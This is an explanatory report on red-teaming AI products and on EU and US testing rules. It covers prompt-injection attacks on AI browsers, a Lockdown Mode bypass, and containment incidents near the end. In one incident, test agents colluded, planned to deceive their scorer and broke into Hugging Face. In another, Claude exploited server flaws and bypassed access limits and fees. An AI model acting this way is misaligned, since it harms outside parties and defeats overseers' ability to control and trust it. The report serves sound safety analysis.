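The reply also doesn't cover every fault found after release. OpenAI's attacking model found the resignation attack in simulation, without real users, so OpenAI could have searched for longer before the launch. But nobody knows when such a search is complete, and a company that waited until it stopped finding attacks might never release anything.

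Pilots also have limits. If none of 1,000 users suffered a theft, then by the same rule of thumb as for repeated tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 victims among a million users. Criminals have little reason to design attacks for a product that few people use. Some attacks also hide what the agent did, so victims may not know they have anything to report.

After a release, independent researchers can examine the product. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that the security company LayerX had found a way to make six AI browser products, including Atlas and the Claude extension, reveal login details. LayerX had warned the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, according to *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026). OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on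 it, and Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX found did not work.

### A problem that may never be fully solved

OpenAI doesn't expect the loop to end. In its December post it compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. It aims to find attacks before criminals do and, like Microsoft's red team, to make attacks require more resources. A user who gives an agent access to a bank account or mailbox therefore accepts some risk, however good the testing is.

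If some attacks will always succeed, a company also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) makes this argument by comparing agents to customer service staff. A company expects callers to fool its staff sometimes, so it caps the refunds staff can give. One injection that outside researchers reported in 2025, which resembled an ordinary work email, worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI now has software that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party and either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

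In June 2026 OpenAI added a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing and agent mode (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). This makes ChatGPT safer by removing much of what Atlas was designed to do. In November researchers found a way around Lockdown Mode that exposed a user's entire chat history, which OpenAI also had to fix, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

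## The EU code and the US bills: repeated tests or approval before release

In the cases so far, companies decided for themselves what to test and when a product was ready to ship. Lawmakers now want a say in both decisions. The European Union asks developers to test their most advanced models repeatedly, from training until retirement. One of three current proposals in the US Congress centres on a single official decision about whether a company may release a model.

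None of the three US proposals is law. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Who the EU code binds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including adversarial testing, on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Roughly, these are models that match the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how a developer can fulfil these duties.

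Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove that it obeys the law. The company can use its adherence to the code as evidence, though according to the code this evidence is not conclusive. For signatories, the European Commission concentrates on checking that they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that they meet them.

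### When the tests are due

| Point in the model's life | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before release | Finish a written framework that sets the testing points and defines acceptable risk |
| During development | Run quick tests, which can be automated, at those points |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment |
| Before a deliberate change ships, if it undermines the earlier safety case | Repeat the full assessment, reusing results that still apply |
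| While the model is in use | Watch for new risks, report serious incidents, and update the report on its most capable models at least every six months |

The developer chooses when to test during development and has to justify the choice. It might test after a certain amount of training, or before it gives the model to more users or lets it use new tools. If a quick test gives a worrying result, the developer has to look more closely or start a full assessment. This flexibility is sensible because lawmakers can't predict when a new ability will appear, but it also lets a developer test rarely and choose easy tests.

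In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must always consider four dangers: biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people.

The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, names red-teaming as one suitable method and requires some open-ended exploration, the kind of testing that revealed GPT-4o's voice imitation. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as the attackers they are worried about could, and must attack any safeguards that the safety case depends on. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable.

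The code gives 20 working days as enough time for most such tests. SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Neither case proves a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and testers who reuse earlier tests need less time. But three days is far less than the code's drafters had in mind.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, doesn't approve a model before release. Under the code, the developer must decide for itself that the risk is acceptable before releasing the model, and send the office a report with its reasons by the release date. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days later if the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version without delay.

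### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Enforcement for models that were already on the market starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and have a model taken off the market, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

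The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also relies heavily on companies for information. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity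 breach within five days.

### The three US proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three US proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
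|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Tests before internal or external use, against government safety standards | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan |

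The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development because it covers models that only a company's own staff use. A model can do damage before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A law that applied only to public release would have had no effect on the test in which that break-in happened. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited such incidents when they asked the Senate for mandatory, independent checks before both internal and external use.

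Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately. OpenAI's two autumn releases were 75 days apart, and at that pace the company could release seven more models in those 18 months.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its lack of fixed standards as a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs independent verifiers, supported an earlier version by arguing that AI changes faster than any law can, according to Capitol Releases. He would prefer competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That could keep the tests up to date, but a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, so the government would have to check the verifiers as well.

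### A model released in March that gains a tool in June

Suppose a developer releases a model in March, after whatever approval the law requires. In June the developer adds a payment tool that lets the model send money for its users.

| Rules | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer and outside testers complete a full assessment, and the developer decides | The developer reassesses the model before the tool ships, if the change is material |
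| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers test the model, and the government approves it | They do so again, if the law treats the new tool as a new release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model before staff or customers use it | They test it again, if the law treats the new tool as a new deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers evaluate the model | They evaluate the tool at the next evaluation, or earlier if the law requires it |

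Hashim and colleagues don't describe any rule for changes after approval, so the June entries for the US proposals are only extrapolations from each proposal's main rule.

The EU code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can undermine an earlier safety case. If the payment tool undermines it, the developer has to complete the new assessment and update its report before the tool ships. Old tests of the model's knowledge of biology may still be valid, but tests of what it can do on its own probably won't be.

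The weak point is the word "material". The code is concerned with large-scale harm, so a tool that lets a thief empty one user's account might not count, though one that made it easy to defraud thousands of people might. The developer is the first to judge this, and by then it already has a launch date for the tool.

If the developer decides in June that the change is too small, the six-month rule still applies. Because the tool has changed what the model can do, the developer would normally have to cover it in an updated report in September, three months after users got the tool. The developer could skip the report if it was about to release a more capable model, or if this model was no longer among its most capable. With a new model every 75 days, these exceptions could apply quite often.

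Regular audits leave a similar gap. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A model audited in March might not be audited again until September.

Approval before release also needs a rule for which later changes require approval. If only new models do, a developer could get a harmless version approved and add dangerous tools later. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's retrained model for Atlas, and leave users exposed in the meantime. The EU code largely avoids this delay, because a change that only removes a weakness doesn't undermine the safety case.

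### When another company adds the tool

Now suppose the developer changes nothing in June, but the company whose email assistant uses this model connects the assistant to a payment service.

The EU's safety chapter binds the model's developer, not the email company. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider the software others will foreseeably build, and to test the model with similar tools. A material change in how other products use the model can require a new assessment. But the developer only has to complete it within a reasonable time after learning of the change, so the payment tool may already be in use.

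The US proposals also focus on models and their developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the June draft did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI.

Many of the faults in earlier cases, such as the incomplete link filter in EchoLeak and the video service's outdated library, were in the product around the model, so testing the model alone would not have found them.

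| Fault | Who is best placed to find it | Does the EU safety chapter require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Model developer | Yes |
| The model obeys orders hidden in emails | Both companies | Only as part of a systemic risk |
| An update makes the model easier to deceive | Both companies, if the developer announces the update | Only as part of a systemic risk |
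| The search shows a junior employee the director's salary letter | Email company | No |
| The payment tool accepts any account number | Email company | No |

Neither company can do all of this work. The email company usually can't get a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer doesn't know which permissions the payment tool has. So the developer should share its test results and announce changes to the model, and the email company should attack the complete assistant before launch and after each change.

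Other laws cover part of the gap. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. An ordinary email assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Gao reports that companies that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if the model's developer gives them poor documentation. This helps them test their products but doesn't require them to.

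The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to care about tools that other companies add. But if the developer were liable even when the email company had left out a basic permission check, the email company would have less reason to be careful.

Lawmakers have a practical reason to start with model developers: there are far fewer of them than there are AI products. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five companies at the frontier, whereas Microsoft alone reviewed nearly 2,500 AI products and features in a year. A regulator could examine every major model but not approve every product. It could still require companies that build products with dangerous tools to keep a record of their end-to-end tests.

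### The case for each approach

A single decision before release makes it clear which version the government approved and whether a company has broken the law by releasing a model without approval. Under the EU code, lawyers could argue for months about whether a change was material. The regulator also has the most leverage before release, when the company needs its consent and no customers depend on the model yet.

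Approval before release is most valuable when a mistake is permanent. If a developer lets the public download a model, nobody can recall the copies, so finding a danger six months later does little good. The case for approval is weaker when a model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still repair or withdraw it.

A duty to test repeatedly suits AI products because models change and attackers learn. Claude Opus 4.5 did well in browser tests in late 2025 but much worse against the stronger attacks of 2026. An official who had approved the product based on the first result would have had no reason to check it again. The drawback is that much of the work falls to the company being checked, which decides when to test and whether a result is serious.

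Either approach needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that an earlier US proposal's approval requirement would be effective only to the extent that the responsible agency could keep up with releases. If five developers each released a model every 75 days and each assessment took 20 working days, the agency would have about two assessments running at any time. A unit of 36 people could handle that. If each developer also released one important tool a month, and each tool took as long to assess, the same unit would have about seven assessments running at a time, with about five people on each.

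A law could reduce that load by listing the changes that require renewed approval, such as adding tools that spend money, run code or contact strangers. Other changes would need only the developer's own tests and a notice to the regulator, and developers could release security fixes immediately.

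## Staged testing compared with a single test before release

Lawmakers are choosing between one official approval and repeated tests. A company with a limited testing budget has a similar choice between spending it all on one nearly finished version and spreading it over the months of development and use.

The best way to compare staged testing with a single test before release would be an experiment in which two teams build the same email assistant with the same number of red-team hours. One team would test in stages and the other only at the end, and the experimenters would count the faults that users met over the following year. None of the companies in the earlier cases did this. Microsoft's 75 percent fall in harmful answers, for instance, came from a repeated cycle, with no one-round version to compare it with.

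Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) doesn't settle the question either, because it did not measure whether staged testing or a single test finds more faults. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, interviewed experts and companies and took part in some exercises. It heard that many developers run one comprehensive round before release, while others test throughout development and use. It advises companies to test again after every major change, because each change alters the chance of harmful output.

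The question also seems open for conventional security products. Liles (2026), in *The times, they are a-changing*, proposes continuous independent testing of such products, but says researchers still have to establish what works and what it costs to sustain.

Without an experiment, it helps to start from particular faults in the email assistant.

| Fault | Single test before release | Staged testing |
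|---|---|---|
| The company should not have let the assistant send email at all | Testers can point this out, but the company has already built everything around it | The team can ask before anyone writes code |
| The search shows junior staff the director's salary letter | Testers can find it shortly before launch | Engineers can find it in the week they build the search |
| A hidden order gets past the filter, the model and the approval step in turn | Testers can find it | Testers can find it, but only once the parts work together |
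| A model update two months after launch weakens the assistant's refusals | Nobody is looking | Engineers can find it when they rerun old tests |
| Criminals invent a new way to hide orders | Nobody is looking | Testers can find it if they keep devising new attacks |

A good single test can find almost any fault the product has at the time. Staged testing finds some of those faults sooner and can also find faults that appear later.

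### What one exercise costs

Ofcom used a fictional example to estimate the work involved in one exercise. A large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. Before launch, the service checks whether the chatbot can produce content that promotes eating disorders. Testers write prompts by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000 variations. Automatic classifiers then evaluate the chatbot's answers.

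| Phase | People | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 2 | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 2 | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 3 | 21 |
| Run the attacks | 11 | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 3 | 30 |
| Write the report | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 12 different people | 143 |

If each phase starts when the previous one ends, the exercise takes 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. The total excludes computing costs, which Ofcom expects to be small for most services, and the cost of repairs. It also covers only one kind of harm. The email assistant could leak passwords, write threats or send money to the wrong person, and each would need its own scenarios.

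Ofcom found no company that publishes the full cost of an exercise, but some have released partial figures. OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4, and each spent between 10 and 40 hours on it over six months, apparently for about $100 an hour. Their pay would total between $50,000 and $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. For the largest developers, time before the launch is probably scarcer than money.

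Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less than the first but gives no figure. In its example, the first three phases take 43 of the 143 person-days, and a company could reuse much of that preparation. It could then spend the remaining 100 person-days on one test or on four rounds of 25 each.

Suppose three of the four rounds come before release and one after, and each day of work has a 3 percent chance of exposing a given fault. The table shows the chance that testers find the fault.

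| When the fault appears | One test of 100 days | Four rounds of 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early in development | 95% | 90% before release, 95% in total |
| Just before the last round ahead of release | 95% | 53% before release, 78% in total |
| Shortly after release | 0% | 53% |

The best argument for testing once is that the single test puts all the effort into the version about to ship, while the staged programme puts half of it into earlier versions. A company with few testers, a simple product and no plans to change it might sensibly keep nearly all its testing time for the release candidate.

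The 3 percent figure is invented, and testing is more productive on some days than others. One person Ofcom interviewed said that testers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. The table also leaves out automatic tests, which take engineers time to write but very little time to rerun. These tests make staging much more affordable because the company can save its human testers for the work that needs them.

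### What a single test does well

When a single test before release produces all the results from one frozen version, nobody has to work out which of them are out of date. The person who reads the report also has to make a clear decision about whether to launch. In a programme with many stages, a team may carry a known fault from one stage to the next because everyone expects somebody else to deal with it.

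However, the test often leads to repairs, and its results then describe a version that nobody will use. In Ofcom's own example, the testers discover that role-play prompts work particularly well and that the chatbot is more likely to produce distressing images than distressing text. The service adds filters for both problems and then launches the chatbot. The example includes no second round of attacks on the new filters.

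Ofcom cites evidence that repairs can fail. In 2023, OpenAI and Google reportedly strengthened the safeguards in ChatGPT-4 and Bard against false news stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the chatbots produced just as many false narratives five months later.

A company may also decide not to make repairs. Experts told Ofcom that companies find it difficult to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to launch. If the test takes place in the last two weeks before release, companies have the least time to add safeguards and the most reason to postpone them.

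Both staged and single tests can use outsiders who had no part in building the product, though people also value single tests for this reason. OpenAI used outsiders at every stage with GPT-4o, and a company can leave a single test to its own staff. Ofcom found that developers, companies that deploy their models, and evaluators hired by these firms seem to run most exercises. Some developers forbid uninvited testing, so an outsider who tries it may lose their account or face legal action.

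According to Ofcom, testers design each exercise for a particular product, and even two exercises within one organisation are hard to compare. This weakens another supposed advantage, that a buyer could compare two email assistants if the same testers spent the same two weeks on each. Testers could use an identical list of attacks on both, but a fixed list tends to make products look safer than they are against attackers who adapt.

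A single test before release has the advantages of a fixed version and a clear decision, while independence and comparability depend on who does the testing and how. A staged programme can have the same advantages if its last step before launch is to test a frozen release candidate. It has to leave enough time for that test, which companies under pressure to release quickly don't always do.

### Repairs and later changes

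The usual argument for testing early is that problems are easier to fix then. If engineers find the problem with the salary letter while building the search, they can correct the permission check before anything depends on it. They may have to rebuild the index, rerun the other tests and explain the delay to customers if a red team finds it two weeks before launch.

This argument is convincing for faults in the basic design, but early testing also takes time, and some of that time is spent on parts that the company later throws away. Suppose an early round takes 25 person-days, and each fault takes two days to repair if found early and ten if found late. If the round finds five faults, it saves 40 days of repairs, which is more than the testing took. If it finds two, it saves only 16. A company could record its own repair times to see which outcome is more realistic. None of the companies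 in the earlier cases has published such figures.

The stronger argument for staging is that products change after the test. If each change has a chance *q* of bringing back a fault that testers had found and engineers had repaired, the chance that at least one of *k* changes does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each change to a product has a 2 percent chance of making the test report wrong about a fault, the chance that the report is wrong about at least one fault after 50 changes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The chance passes 50 percent at the 35th change, which a company that changes its product every working day would reach in seven weeks.

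If the company instead reruns a set of tests after every change, and these catch nine out of ten returning faults, the chance that one gets through over the 50 changes falls to about 10 percent. (A company that stores the attacks from its single test and reruns them in this way has already started to test in stages.)

Real changes vary in risk. Changing a button's colour will almost never weaken a safeguard, while switching to a new model may weaken several at once. The calculation also leaves out entirely new faults, which stored tests may not catch.

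In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) recommends that teams record which changes require them to rerun each test. For example, a team should rerun a test for leaks of private documents whenever it changes the model, the search index, the access rules or the way the product displays answers.

Faults that appear after release may lie entirely outside the model. In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, so Anthropic began its investigation only late in the month. Even an excellent test of the model before release would not have found these bugs. They affected the quality of the answers and not their security, but a safeguard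 could fail in the same way.

### What company surveys can show

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat measured how often AI failures get past testing before release, but the figures don't compare staged testing with a single test. In October 2026, 42 percent of respondents who test AI before release said that failures had got past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers, according to Kota. Across the surveys, roughly 42 to 52 percent of companies that test before release had shipped an agent or AI feature in the past year that passed internal tests and later failed in use.

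Other figures from the same series are higher. In a survey of 157 enterprises published in July, half had shipped an agent that passed the company's tests and then failed a customer (VentureBeat, 2026). *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) puts the share with a failure that customers saw at 61 percent in August. These numbers do not establish a rise in August or an improvement by October, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part, and the reported questions differ.

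They do show that passing a test before release is no guarantee. Many respondents seem to agree. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share who expect to keep human approval for changes rose from 20 percent in July to 42 percent in August.

But the surveys don't show that staged testing works better. A company that tests "before release" may also have tested every component during development and may still be testing now, so the 42 percent can include companies with thorough staged programmes as well as companies that tested once. The figure also doesn't show how many failures companies without any tests would have had.

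Even separate figures for the two groups could mislead, because companies release updates at different rates. Suppose every release has a 2 percent chance of a failure that the tests miss. A company with five releases a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a company with 50 has about a 64 percent chance. Their tests are equally good, but the second company is far more likely to answer yes. Companies that test in stages may well release updates most often.

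Companies that test in stages may notice more failures. A company that doesn't monitor its assistant after launch may honestly report none, even if a customer received somebody else's invoice. A useful survey would ask companies how many releases they made, how they looked for faults afterwards and how serious the failures were.

Kota also reports that 24 percent of October's respondents let agents change live products without human review, and that this group had far more failures slip past its tests. The lack of review may be the cause, or these companies may make more changes.

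### Government testers who come back

Outside testers can examine a model at more than one stage. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

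A year later, both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into a lasting partnership in which both institutes could test Anthropic's systems "at various stages of model development". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) stresses that the company's agreements are voluntary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, writes that the evaluations led both companies to make concrete security improvements.

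This is evidence that repeated outside testing leads to repairs. But the accounts come from the companies and institutes that took part, all of which have reasons to present the work as a success. The accounts also can't show what the same testers would have found in one long visit before release.

Repeated access has some likely advantages. Testers who return don't have to learn the company's systems again, and they can check whether a repair worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a small but concrete example. The three investigators, who examined the Hugging Face break-in on behalf of METR, had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Between visits, they told OpenAI that their collection of agent records was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller one. They didn't learn until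 the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name, so a single visit would have left that mistake in the report.

A long relationship can also weaken independence. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with companies and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. One-time testers face the same pressure if they hope to be invited back.

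Companies give this access voluntarily, so they can also reduce it. The UK institute had tested OpenAI's models for at least a year by September 2025, but in 2026 it did not have enough time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra. A law could protect both single and repeated tests by guaranteeing testers a minimum period and the right to publish their findings.

### Harm during the tests themselves

An agent can harm outsiders before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, whereas a chatbot in a closed test could only write text. Wijk and colleagues describe how the break-in happened.

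On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. An agent with one of these tasks set up a message board in the store, and about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

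Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. Their reasoning assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had not built that check. By 11 July, about 700 of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Anthropic's agents have also affected outsiders during tests, though less seriously. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the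 sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

These incidents matter more for staged testing because it involves more runs, often with versions that don't yet have all their safeguards. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 affects something outside the test. A single set of 500 runs has a 0.5 percent chance of causing at least one incident. Repeating the set after each of 50 changes takes 25,000 runs and raises the chance to 22 percent. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but OpenAI's agents worked together and did things that none of them could have done alone. Developers therefore need to separate test agents from one another as well as from the internet, and a shared software store can be enough to connect them.

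This risk also depends on the kind of test. A threat snapshot carries almost none, because it ends before any software acts on the model's output. A test with an imitation mail tool is also fairly safe. The risk is much greater when a model with weakened safeguards has working tools and a live connection, so developers should delay that combination until they have tested the containment.

Instructing an agent to stay inside the test is not enough. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, warns in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that an agent may reinterpret or even change a safety instruction it can read. The firm agrees on test accounts, forbidden actions and stopping conditions before testing begins, and checks whether controls outside the agent enforce the limits.

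Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has added that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found configuration mistakes that models had used.

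These controls may not be enough as agents improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers warn better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Imitation websites may lack the odd forms and broken pages that led Claude to do something unexpected on real ones. Some faults will then appear only in a limited release, when users are already exposed to them.

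Containment failures can also interrupt testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). During such a pause, a company with a staged programme would still have its earlier results, while one that had planned only a single test would have to delay the release or ship an untested product.
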